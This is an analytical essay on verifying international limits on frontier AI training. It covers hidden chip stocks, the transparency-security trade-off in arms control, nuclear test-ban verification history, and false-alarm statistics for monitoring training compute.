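A 70 MW data centre needs builders, electricians, technicians and researchers. Suppose 200 people know that a site is hidden, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If only 20 people know, the chance falls to about 18%.

The 200 people may not decide independently whether to report the site. The same threat of prison could silence them all, and most may not know that the site is undeclared. Baker and colleagues are as unsure about national intelligence as they are about whistleblowers and interviews. Interviews also require inspectors to know whom to interview. False reports are possible too, since a technician who sees guards and unmarked servers may be looking at permitted intelligence work.

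*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes starting with people and organisations likely to do forbidden research, as intelligence agencies have done when looking for secret weapons programmes. Agencies could watch for unusual hiring or chip rentals, interview researchers and those close to them, and offer anonymous ways to report. Its more aggressive ideas include sting operations and lie detectors, which could lead to false accusations.

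Intelligence agencies can gather evidence from places that inspectors can't reach, but an agency that reveals its evidence may lose its source. If it withholds the evidence, other governments may have to take its word.

### Old stocks, new factories and small sites

New chips are the easiest to track, because inspectors can follow them from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if this tracking worked, the search for hidden chips would matter only when an agreement began, though the stock would already be large by then. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by the forecasting group AI Futures Project on a proposed US–Chinese agreement, estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% of the 20.2 million chips would be about 300,000, six times as many as in the ledger example.

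Hidden chips would wear out, and their owner could not easily replace them. But if training efficiency tripled every year, then after three years 50,000 chips could do what 1.35 million could do at the start. Even if half had failed by then, the cluster would be more dangerous than when its owner hid it.

The ledger is less reliable when a state makes its own chips, because the state that might cheat also keeps the records. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for advanced chips infeasible today, given the size and complexity of such plants. Under-reporting at a known factory is a more immediate problem. Suppose a factory processes enough silicon for 1.2 million chips a year and half of them work. If it claims that only 45% work, 60,000 working chips go unrecorded. Real success rates vary, which makes a false one hard to spot, so inspectors would need to watch the testing line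 or compare reported output with purchases of memory.

Spreading the hidden chips over small sites changes the odds for each source differently. The table gives a rough judgement for the 50,000 chips.

| Source | One site of 50,000 chips, 70 MW | Fifty sites of 1,000 chips, 1.4 MW each |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Good chance, unless the owner disguises the site | Poor, because the cooling looks ordinary |
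| Thermal images | Possible, but untested | Poor |
| Electricity records | Good, if the utility cooperates | Poor |
| Sales and customs records | Show that chips are missing, but not where they are | The same |
| Location checks | Good for chips that must answer regularly; none for others | The same |
| Staff and informants | Fair, because many people work in one place | Uncertain: more sites could leak, but each has fewer staff |

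Even one of these small sites could seriously damage an agreement. At the same effective rate, 1,000 chips would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days. Verifiers can't rely on satellites to check a limit that low, so they would depend mainly on chip records and informants.

The owner also has more to hide with fifty sites. If verifiers had a 2% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, they would have a 64% chance of finding at least one. That site would hold only 1,000 of the missing chips, but their serial numbers, suppliers and network connections could lead verifiers to the rest.

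## Why do states refuse inspections that would reassure their rivals?

Hidden chips would be much easier to find if states let inspectors go wherever they liked. Most states refuse, including some that have no breach to hide. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains this with a formal model of two states, one of which may arm in secret. Both could save money by agreeing to avoid an arms race. But inspections that reveal whether a state is arming may also reveal how to defeat it. Coe and Vaynman call this the *transparency–security trade-off*. The harm that a monitored party expects from the extra information is its *disclosure cost*.

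### A deal without inspections

In the model, the two states divide something they both want, such as territory or influence, over many rounds. In each round, the monitoring state either offers a share or takes costly action, such as an attack, sanctions or its own arms build-up. The arming state decides whether to allow monitoring, whether to accept the offer, and whether to invest in weapons. The monitoring state learns of any investment that succeeds, because the arming state wants to use its new strength in bargaining, but it may not detect an investment that fails.

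Without a deal, the arming state invests in arms, and its rival either tolerates this or responds. The arming state also stays closed to monitoring, even though both sides know it is arming. Coe and Vaynman explain in an online appendix that it does so to protect its position in a conflict, since its intentions are already known.

Under a deal, the monitoring state offers a larger share for as long as it detects no cheating. If it relies on its own intelligence, a deal is possible only when:

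*δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]*

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Worth of a payoff next round, compared with the same payoff now | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that an investment in arms succeeds within one round | 0.2 |
| τ | Chance that the monitoring state detects an investment that has not yet succeeded | To be found |
| k | Cost of investing for one round | 0.1 |
| S | What the two states together gain from keeping the deal, compared with what they would get if it collapsed | 1 |
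| W | What the arming state can expect from a conflict once it has armed | W − V = 5 |
| V | What the arming state gets if its rival catches it and the deal collapses | W − V = 5 |

The right side is the temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from arming minus its cost. The left side is what the arming state puts at risk. Its rival can offer at most S as a reward for compliance, because a larger reward would leave the rival worse off than no deal. The arming state loses the reward if its investment in arms succeeds, or if the investment fails and the rival detects it.

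With the illustrative values in the table, the temptation is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.8. The left side is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8τ), or 0.18 + 0.72τ. A deal is therefore possible only if τ is at least 0.62 ÷ 0.72, which means unaided intelligence must detect arming about 86% of the time. The prize is worth 1 in each round and 10 over all rounds, so S = 1 means that the deal's collapse would destroy a tenth of everything at stake.

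Slower arming makes a deal much easier. If λ were 0.1, a detection rate of 32% would be enough. A smaller gain from cheating also helps, which is why Coe and Vaynman expect a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons to need less monitoring than a complete ban. But if W − V were 6, the required rate would be 111%, so no amount of monitoring could support a deal. Coe and Vaynman avoid this case by assuming that rounds are short, so that arming rarely succeeds before a rival can react. This assumption is safe for battleships, which take years to build, but less safe for weapons a state can finish in weeks.

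### A deal with inspections

If intelligence detects only 60% of attempts, the arming state can make up the difference by admitting inspectors. The deal must then satisfy the same inequality with a higher τ. S and V may also change, because the rival could punish cheating with an attack and would now know the state's weaknesses.

It must also satisfy a condition that protects the inspected state. The monitoring state could use what its inspectors have learned to start a conflict, and the inspected state could expel the inspectors and arm openly. A deal has to give each state at least as much as it would get that way, and there is only so much to share:

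*1 + δX − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)*

X is what the monitoring state can expect from a conflict with a state that has accepted inspections. Suppose that a conflict without inspections would give the monitoring state 6 and the arming state 3, and that successful arming would raise the arming state's figure to 8. If the other values are unchanged, X can be no more than about 6.1. Inspections that raised detection to 90% and moved 0.05 of the conflict's value from the inspected state to its rival would satisfy both conditions, because X would be only 6.05. If inspections raised X to 6.3, they would fail however much they detected. In this example, a military advantage of little more than 1% of the total is enough to rule out inspections.

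Coe and Vaynman find that without the trade-off, states could always reach a deal and monitoring would never need to be perfect. When both states can arm, a severe trade-off for either one is enough to prevent an agreement. Their model leaves out false alarms. They say a modest rate would not change the results much, but a high one would make deals harder to sustain because a state might be punished despite complying.

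### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three arms races that together account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries.

After the Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. Iraq had suspended them by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites belonging to his Special Security Office. Inspectors had good reason to look there, since the palaces were large enough to hide weapons work and the office was in charge of hiding it. But Saddam lived in the palaces, the same office guarded him, and the United States was backing attempts to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters.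 In recordings captured later, Saddam and his officials discussed whether the latest inspection request endangered the regime. Senior American officials took Iraq's refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspectors because spies could see them under construction. Armies and air forces were harder to limit because conscription let a country expand its army quickly and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. France wanted inspections, which had worked in Germany after the First World War, but Britain refused them. In 1932 the British Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which was acceptable only while other countries did not know. The United States worried that Japan would learn too much about American defences in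 the Philippines. Disclosure can damage a state's alliances as well as help its enemies. British ministers feared that inspections would show France how little Britain's promise to defend it was worth.

The CIA recognised the trade-off as early as 1951, when it compared what each superpower would learn if inspectors counted the other's forces. It expected the Soviet Union to learn a great deal about atomic research, and the United States to learn more about general conditions in a closed country. During the failed 1964 talks on a missile freeze, American officials privately disliked the inspections they were proposing in public. SALT I succeeded in 1972 without inspections, which Coe and Vaynman credit to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe later gave more weight to physical differences between missiles and space rockets. Either factor would have raised τ, so the model can't show which mattered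 more.

The INF Treaty is the clearest example of a deal with intrusive inspections. The United States first proposed access to any missile-related site at any time. Officials in Washington called this the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it could have let Soviet inspectors into a Kellogg's cereal factory. The CIA recommended having no inspections at all. The two sides settled on narrower access, including a scanner at Votkinsk that could identify a banned missile without revealing the technical details of a permitted one. Soviet officials still complained later that its images were several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

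This evidence is strongest where officials spoke in private, as in the Iraqi recordings and the British cabinet papers, because a government that complains of espionage in public may only want an excuse to refuse inspections. The INF talks are also useful because the same two states rejected one form of inspection and accepted another within a few years.

### Is domestic politics the real obstacle?

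Earlier scholars mostly blamed domestic politics, arguing that hawks demand more monitoring than the other side will accept, and the agreement fails at home. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks and doves disagree mainly about how likely cheating is and how much it would matter. If monitoring revealed only whether a state was cheating, leaders could give the most sceptical faction all the monitoring it wanted.

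That is a good answer to hawks who want better verification, but it does not address opponents who would reject even a perfectly verifiable agreement. Coe and Vaynman say that even people who want military superiority should prefer to get it as cheaply as possible. But a government that expects to win an arms race may not believe any agreement would leave it as far ahead as winning would.

Politics also plays a large part in their own account of the INF Treaty. During the second round of talks, from 1985 to 1987, Soviet political leaders concluded that their generals were using secrecy to hide disorder and incompetence. When General Akhromeev objected that inspectors in Europe would "see all that shame", the politicians outvoted him. Politicians rather than generals were now judging the risk of inspections, though the risk itself had not fallen much.

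There is a similar dispute about military AI. IPG-Journal's *Kein Wille, keine Kontrolle* ("No Will, No Control") argues that the main obstacle to controlling it is a lack of political will rather than the difficulty of verification. It points out that nuclear inspections never covered whole arsenals and suggests that states could submit only their riskiest models for testing. But a state's riskiest model may also be the one it most wants to protect, so the risks of disclosure could explain part of that lack of will.

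Political change may help explain when states overcome these obstacles. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman catalogues about 225 arms-control agreements since 1713 and argues that states are more likely to sign one when a rival's politics become volatile, for example after a change of leader or during public unrest.

Suppose a government is 90% sure that its rival would cheat, so it signs nothing. If the rival gets a new leader and the estimate falls to 60%, an agreement becomes worth the risk, but only with intrusive monitoring. Vaynman also describes states that had expected their rivals to cooperate and relied on informal understandings. When these states become less sure, they may want a written agreement with light monitoring, such as exchanges of data. The government doesn't need to know that the new leader is friendlier in either case.

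This argument adds to Coe and Vaynman's model, in which each state already knows how tempted the other is to cheat. The INF Treaty fits the argument, since Washington was unsure what Gorbachev intended and Moscow was watching Reagan lose support at home. The treaty also fits the simpler explanation that Gorbachev wanted a deal more than his predecessors had.

### What would monitoring of AI reveal?

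If two states agreed to declare every large training run, an undeclared run would be the equivalent of secret arming in the model. Here λ is the chance that the run produces an important AI model before the other state can react, and it could be high. The 50,000 hidden chips in the earlier example would pass the draft treaty's limit in 14 hours. W − V is the advantage from that AI model, and nobody knows how large it would be. Daley, writing in War on the Rocks in August 2026, notes that if a large lead in AI proved lasting and decisive, the leading state would have no incentive to accept monitoring.

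S is also uncertain because a training run can produce something a company can sell, whereas Coe and Vaynman treat arming as a pure cost. They mention that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, which would have been easy to check but might have done too much damage to their economies. A ban on all large training runs has the same drawback, while a duty to declare them would preserve most of their commercial value.

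Daley expects that monitors at data centres with both civilian and military users could learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work and how a laboratory organises its training. Confidential computation, which lets a verifier check work without seeing its contents, could protect some of this information.

| What a rival could learn | How monitoring might expose it | Could confidential computation protect it? |
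|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Repeating parts of a training run | Mostly, if the hardware is secure and only short, agreed results leave it |
| Training methods | Checks on code, or the order and length of runs | Partly. It can hide code and data, but a power meter may still show when runs start and stop |
| Military use | Job records, or a site that refuses ordinary checks | Partly. It can hide what a job does, but a gap in the records may show where secret work takes place |
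| Spare capacity | Chip counts and records of use | Partly. A program could confirm that the totals agree without releasing them, but anyone who counts the chips learns the capacity |
| Targets for sabotage | Visits that show power supplies, cooling and cables | No, because inspectors see the equipment itself |

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), an earlier article by Vaynman, calls the trade-off "immutable" when the information needed to check compliance is a list of targets. Its example is an agreement that makes states reveal the locations of their military bases. This matters less for the largest AI data centres, because their locations are already public. An inspection would still reveal details such as which transformer or cooling pipe could shut a site down, and a full declaration would reveal the smaller sites that satellites miss.

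Cryptography also doesn't stop inspectors from spying. As in Iraq, an inspector with a legitimate task may be working for an intelligence agency, and could memorise a floor plan or plant a device.

States can keep inspectors out of their most sensitive places. Coe and Vaynman point out that the nuclear deal with Iran provided for extensive monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no monitoring of military bases. An AI agreement could likewise exempt classified data centres but let inspectors count the chips that went in. The count would limit how much undeclared training the site could do, but it would also reveal the site's capacity to a rival.

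### Better analysis also helps spies

According to Daley, new technology can let states verify more while intruding less, but a rival can use the same analysis that detects a forbidden training run to draw other conclusions from the data. A series of signed reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of broken or idle chips might reveal how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine these with satellite images, job advertisements and purchases to estimate when the next model will be ready. It could also store the data and analyse them again years later with better AI.

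Daley argues that these problems make one another worse. Inspections that give more assurance also expose more secrets, so states restrict what monitors can see, which leaves uncertainty about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement point to that uncertainty and demand more assurance. Better analysis doesn't necessarily end the cycle, because a state that expects its rival to infer more from the same data has reason to release less.

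His remedy builds on what *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* calls "demonstrable control" over information. A monitoring tool has this property if it can collect only what the two sides agreed on and the inspected state can confirm this. A camera with a fixed, low resolution is an example. Researchers have tried to build such tools for nuclear warheads, including methods that would confirm that two objects are the same without revealing their design. Proving that a tool has no hidden abilities can be awkward, though, because its owner may have to reveal how it works.

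Daley extends this idea to the whole agreement and calls it *filterability*. He wants the evidence of compliance to be technically and institutionally separable from the secrets around it, rather than relying on inspectors' promises to ignore what they don't need. The inspected state should also be able to verify what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. A report limited to "the declared jobs account for these chips" would be closer to this standard than a full job log. Daley concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state. No agreement is likely to test it soon, because the US–China dialogue announced in September has no verification mechanism (War on the Rocks, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026).

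A neutral organisation could also see the raw data and release only its findings to the two sides. Coe and Vaynman suggest this as one way to ease the trade-off, but both sides would have to trust the organisation to report cheating and keep out spies. The CIA's reported use of the UN inspections in Iraq shows why a state might hesitate.

### Is the cycle inevitable?

Daley claims only that improving one part of the system can make another part worse. Whether it does depends on what the agreement itself adds to a rival's knowledge. Much of what AI could infer from satellite images, job advertisements and purchases is available with or without an agreement. Better analysis of that material makes every state easier to spy on but gives no state an extra reason to refuse to sign. It also raises τ, so it may make some deals possible without inspections.

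Compliance data are different, because a state can withhold them by refusing to sign. How much they reveal depends heavily on how the report is designed. If every site sent a "pass" or "fail" at noon each day, a long run of passes would reveal almost nothing about its experiments, even to a much better AI system. Most of the exposure would come from the fails, which the operator would have to explain. If 1% of checks at compliant sites failed, a country with 100 such sites would have to explain about one failure a day. Better analysis that reduced these false alarms would both protect secrets and improve verification, which is the opposite of the effect Daley fears.

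The cycle is harder to escape if AI also makes cheating easier to hide. Monitors would then need more access to keep the same detection rate, and each increase would reveal more. The information they collect is also hard to contain. Two states could agree to keep raw records in a jointly guarded building and destroy them after a year, but neither could confirm that the other had made no copies, and neither could erase what the other's inspectors remembered.

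Domestic demands for more assurance need not keep growing. Panda lists avoiding worst-case thinking among the lessons of nuclear verification, but governments may also need a practical reason to stop asking for more. In the INF talks, that reason was reciprocity. American officials dropped their demand for inspections at any time and place once they considered what Soviet inspectors would see in the United States. Iraq had no right to inspect American sites, so Washington could keep demanding access without giving any in return. Under a reciprocal agreement on AI, American officials who wanted to enter every Chinese data centre would have to let Chinese inspectors into every American one.

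## How much uncertainty is acceptable, and who decides?

Even governments willing to consider inspections have to decide how much doubt they can accept. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union seemed close to banning all nuclear tests. The Soviet Union would accept at most three inspections a year on its territory, and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that August left underground testing legal.

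### Three inspections or seven

The inspectors' main job would have been to rule out earthquakes. An underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, and a distant seismograph records both. In ADST's oral history *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016), an American participant recalls that a suspicious "wiggle on the seismograph" would have entitled the Americans to send a team to the site.

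Experts from both sides met in Geneva in 1958 to work out how many suspicious cases there would be. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, recount that the experts had data from only one underground nuclear explosion. The experts accepted only one way to recognise an explosion, the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outwards, so the ground should first move up at every station, while an earthquake should first pull it down at some of them. The experts recommended a network of 160 to 170 land stations, which they expected to identify 90% of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to look into the rest, which the Soviet side put at 20 a year and the Americans at 100.

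New American data soon made the problem look worse. In 1959 a US Air Force seismologist told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China could not be told apart from 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s the true number had proved to be about zero. The physicist Albert Latter also calculated that exploding a bomb in a large cavity might make its signal up to 300 times weaker, though an expert panel thought a factor of ten more likely.

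The CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* considered it possible that there would be 100 inspection requests in a year. Suppose each request concerned a different unexplained tremor, and one of the tremors was a hidden test. If inspectors chose at random, three visits would have a 3% chance of finding the test and seven would have a 7% chance. With 20 tremors, the chances would be 15% and 35%. With three tremors, three visits would cover them all. Inspectors would do better by starting with the most suspicious cases. But their chance of finding the test would still depend at least as much on the number of unexplained tremors, which nobody knew, as on the number of visits.

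Daley wrote in War on the Rocks that both numbers were political judgements about how much remaining doubt a government should accept. The bargaining supports him. According to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, the United States suggested 20 inspections in 1960 and the Soviet Union offered three. The Arms Control Association recounts that Moscow withdrew the offer in 1961, then told Kennedy in December 1962 that it would accept at most two or three.

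That second offer rested partly on a misunderstanding. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* explains that Soviet officials thought the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had offered two to four inspections. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. No interpreter had been present. In July 1963 Khrushchev ruled out all inspections.

Both sides also used technical doubt to support what they already wanted. American opponents of a ban stressed every way a state might hide a test. Soviet delegates refused to consider the new American data because the seismometers were not the agreed type. The Soviets had a better argument that the American averages should not include readings from about 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres from an explosion, where signals are naturally weak. Including them made explosions look smaller, so more earthquakes resembled explosions and more inspections seemed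 necessary.

Richards and Zavales trace much of the trouble to governments asking technical experts whether a monitoring system was good enough, which is a political question. By the late 1960s, seismologists had the monitoring capability the United States had wanted in 1963. Nobody could have been sure in 1963 that they would, but the doubt had serious consequences, as six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

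### "Adequate" and "effective"

The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, studied test-ban monitoring in 1988. The study's *Executive Summary* explains that calling a treaty verifiable or unverifiable requires a value judgement. That judgement depends on the treaty's benefits, how likely cheating is, and how much an undetected breach would matter. On this view, a complete test ban could be adequately verifiable even if very small explosions might escape notice.

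Under Nixon and Ford, the American government considered verification "adequate" if it would reveal cheating on a scale that mattered. *The Politics of Verification* (Van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes how the two administrations applied this standard to a limit on the size of nuclear tests. Monitors might misjudge a single large test, but they would notice a series of them, and one test would gain the Soviet Union little.

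Reagan's officials preferred "effective" verification. In 1988 Paul Nitze, who advised Reagan on arms control, explained this as the ability to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and keep the violator from benefiting. The two standards are nearly the same on paper, but officials could apply them very differently. That year the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told Congress that the aim was to verify Soviet compliance "beyond reasonable doubt". Doubt therefore counted against the Soviets, rather than protecting them as it would protect the accused in a criminal court.

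Mayhew and colleagues note that each state decides for itself what counts as a "significant" violation and an "acceptable" chance of detecting it, and that negotiators then agree on a standard both sides can accept. That standard has to get stricter as arsenals shrink. Hiding 10% of 4,000 warheads matters much less than hiding 10% of 100, and if every state had disarmed, one or two hidden warheads could matter a great deal.

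### The 150-kiloton limit

Nixon and Brezhnev agreed in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of July 1974 to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. One of the negotiators recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that the delegation left the number to the two leaders. Van der Vink and Paine report that the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and that Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. His secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, then raised the figure because the defence secretary insisted on at least 150. Seismologists could have monitored any of these limits. The highest was probably chosen because it interfered least with American weapons work.

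Estimating the size of a test, its *yield*, takes two steps. Seismologists measure the strength of the signal at many stations, then convert it into kilotons with a formula based on explosions of known size:

*magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for the local rock*

The American formula came from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. Hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of the signal, while the cold, solid rock under the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, transmits it strongly. The same explosion therefore looks larger in Kazakhstan. American scientists had seen this effect in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska.

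The government kept its own formula secret, but Richards and Zavales quote published formulas for the Nevada and Kazakhstan sites. By the Kazakhstan formula, a 150-kiloton test there has a magnitude of about 6.1. Applying the Nevada formula to that magnitude gives a yield of about 470 kilotons.

Both countries began observing the limit in 1976, and the US Air Force soon reported Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration protested in private, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific reviewers agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a correction for the rock. But to be sure of never underestimating a Soviet test, they recommended only about half the correction the data suggested. With half the correction, the published formulas would still put a 150-kiloton test at about 265 kilotons. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet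 Union of "likely" violations.

The estimates also had a random error, which officials described as a "factor of two", meaning that 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defence Department witnesses told Congress that a test estimated at 150 kilotons might therefore be as large as 300. A government planning to cheat could not choose the error it would get, however. Van der Vink and Paine point out that a 300-kiloton test had only about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to be within the limit, and the same chance of appearing to exceed 600 kilotons.

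OTA's *Executive Summary* reports that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. About as many American tests did when analysts used the same methods. This would be expected if both countries tested up to the 150-kiloton limit, because about half of tests at exactly that yield will appear to exceed it.

Better information could have settled much of this. Once both sides had ratified the treaty, they were to exchange the yields of two past tests from each testing area, which would have shown how the local rock affected the signal. Some senators held up ratification because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests well enough. This delayed the exchange until 1988, even though the data would have reduced their doubt.

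### The Joint Verification Experiment

Reagan wanted a different method, called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The explosion's shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which it shortens gives the yield. The administration expected this to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3. OTA concluded that distant seismographs could do about as well once scientists had calibrated them for the Soviet site.

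In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure one of its nuclear tests. At the Nevada test, CORRTEX gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismographs had measured 140 kilotons. American officials said the test complied with the treaty, and they were probably right, because the excess was well within CORRTEX's error. The United States had not always made the same allowance for Soviet tests. The two governments had also agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, an agreement negotiators called the "whoops" clause.

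The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the experiment led to ratification in December 1990. That year's American compliance report dropped the word "likely" and said only that "past evidence suggested" some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit.

Van der Vink and Paine argue that officials exaggerated the uncertainty to put off a complete test ban. They quote a former defence official who wrote in 1988 that some colleagues regarded CORRTEX's limitations as virtues. CORRTEX needs a cable next to the bomb, so it cannot detect a secret test. Paine was not neutral, since he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had set up seismic stations in the Soviet Union with Soviet scientists. On the other side, the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated Soviet violations as fact.

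The technical error is easier to establish than the motive. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, also blamed the false charges on a failure to allow properly for geology. *Lies that stopped a test ban* further claims that the charges were known to be false when first made, but a poor correction for geology does not prove that.

### A factor of two in training compute

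Suppose two states ban training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and monitors estimate each run's compute from power readings and chip records. Their estimates have the same kind of error as the seismologists' did, so 95% fall between half the true figure and twice it. If the error is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the estimate follows a bell curve, then:

*standard deviation of the logarithm = ln 2 ÷ 1.96 ≈ 0.354*

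The estimate for a run exactly at the limit will exceed the limit half the time. The monitors might therefore raise an alarm only when an estimate exceeds 1.5 times the limit. Since ln 1.5 is 0.405, or 1.15 standard deviations, a run at the limit would set off the alarm about 13% of the time. A run at twice the limit goes undetected only if its estimate is at least 0.81 standard deviations too low, so the alarm catches it about 79% of the time.

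| Alarm set at | Run at the limit: chance of an alarm | Run of 1.5 times the limit | Run of twice the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limit | 50% | 87% | 97.5% |
| 1.25 times the limit | 26% | 70% | 91% |
| 1.5 times the limit | 13% | 50% | 79% |
| Twice the limit | 2.5% | 21% | 50% |
| 1.5 times, averaging two independent estimates | 5% | 50% | 87% |
| 1.5 times, with error cut to a factor of 1.3 | 0.1% | 50% | 98% |

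A low alarm threshold makes honest developers stay well below the compute limit. If the threshold is set at the limit, a developer who wants no more than a 2.5% chance of an alarm has to plan to use only half the permitted compute. A high threshold encourages developers to treat it as the real limit. If it is set at twice the limit, a run that exceeds the limit by 50% would go undetected 79% of the time. When breaches are rare, most alarms may be false even at a sensible threshold.

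Repeated runs make both detection and false alarms more likely. A developer that made three runs at twice the limit would have less than a 1% chance of escaping the 1.5 alarm every time. If honest developers made 20 runs at the limit in a year, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 93%.

Better measurement helps more than changing the alarm threshold. The last two rows of the table show fewer false alarms and more breaches caught. Seismologists expected similar gains from combining different kinds of seismic wave.

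Averaging does not remove an error that all the estimates share. Chip utilisation might cause such an error, as the rock under Kazakhstan did. Suppose the monitors assume 40% utilisation, as in their own country's data centres, but the rival's engineers manage only 25%. That assumption will inflate every estimate by a factor of 1.6, and a run at the limit will set off the 1.5 alarm 57% of the time. If cautious monitors applied only half the correction, as the Air Force did, the run would still set off the alarm 31% of the time.

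The two states could find this error with their own joint experiment, by measuring a run of known size in each country. They should do it before ratification, because doubts about the method could otherwise keep it from being tested. Each state should also apply the method to its own runs. Officials who have seen it measure one of their own legal runs at 40% over the limit may be slower to accuse a rival on the same evidence.

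### When detection comes too late

Nixon and Ford could tolerate a factor-of-two uncertainty partly because a single oversized test would gain the Soviet Union little. But a single AI training run might produce the model that the agreement was meant to prevent. Daley therefore asks whether monitors would detect a breach soon enough for the warning to be useful.

At the effective rate used in earlier examples, 10,000 chips reach 10²⁵ FLOP after 29 days and twice that after 58. Accurate estimates would pass the 1.5 alarm on about day 43. If the monitors received records once a week and took a week to analyse them, they might not know until day 57, one day before the run ended. With monthly records, they could easily find out only after the run ended.

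By then it may be too late to undo the breach. Someone could copy the 800 gigabytes of weights from the earlier example over a 10-gigabit connection in 11 minutes. Inspectors under the INF Treaty could watch workers destroy a missile, but inspectors who watch a developer delete a file still don't know whether another copy exists.

One answer is to act on the expected total instead of the running total. Before a run starts, monitors could multiply the number of chips by their speed and the planned number of days, and ask for changes if the result is too high. Another is to set the limit well below the level that worries governments, much as the IAEA bases its deadlines on how long a bomb takes to make. If governments thought the danger began at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a limit of 10²⁵ would give monitors another 87 days if the run used 10,000 chips, or about nine days if it used 100,000.

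### After an alarm

In 1958, the Western delegates wanted every unexplained tremor to lead to an inspection, while the Soviet delegates wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member. The Western rule could have led to dozens of inspections of harmless earthquakes. The Soviet rule would have let a member under suspicion block its own inspection.

Several later treaties set up commissions where the parties could raise concerns before making a formal accusation. Mayhew and colleagues advise using these commissions early and confidentially, because governments find it hard to back down once a dispute is public. In Daley's scheme for computing, technical staff would ask for *managed access*, in which inspectors see what they need while the host protects unrelated secrets.

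An agreement might combine these ideas as follows, with illustrative numbers:

| Finding | Response | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| An estimate between 1 and 1.5 times the limit | Technical staff ask questions in confidence, and the developer supplies job records | 5 days |
| An estimate above 1.5 times the limit, or a poor answer | The developer pauses the run while staff repeat samples of it | 10 days |
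| The samples do not match, or the developer refuses access | Inspectors visit under managed access, and a joint commission meets | 14 days |
| The commission confirms a breach, or cannot agree | Governments apply responses set out in the agreement, from extra inspections to suspending some of their own obligations | Fixed in advance |

The pause matters most because, without it, a developer could answer questions slowly while the run continued. A pause makes delay cost the developer money. It would also cost honest companies money, since 13% of runs at the limit would trigger a pause. At $2 per chip per hour, leaving 10,000 chips idle for ten days would cost $4.8 million, though the developer could offset some of that by using the chips to serve customers.

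The last step, responding to a violation, is the hardest to write. If one side breaks a trade agreement, the other can respond with a tariff of its own. Responding to a forbidden training run with another might restore the balance between the two states, but there would then be two dangerous models. Extra inspections or a lower limit for the violator would avoid this, if the violator accepted them.

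### When governments do nothing

Sceptics think all of this misses the real problem, which is what happens to violators after they are caught. Fred Iklé, later a senior defence official under Reagan, made this case in the early 1960s, arguing that "detecting violations is not enough". Dodge (2026) argues in *Enduring Arms Control Myths* that democracies usually handle violations badly. Leaders who have promised that a treaty will make the country safer don't want to announce that it has failed, so they delay the accusation and then respond weakly.

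One of her examples is a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's edge, facing outwards, and this one was far inland. The United States discovered it in 1983 but did not formally call it a violation until 1985, and the Soviet Union admitted the breach only in 1989. Dodge credits the admission to political change in Moscow rather than to American pressure.

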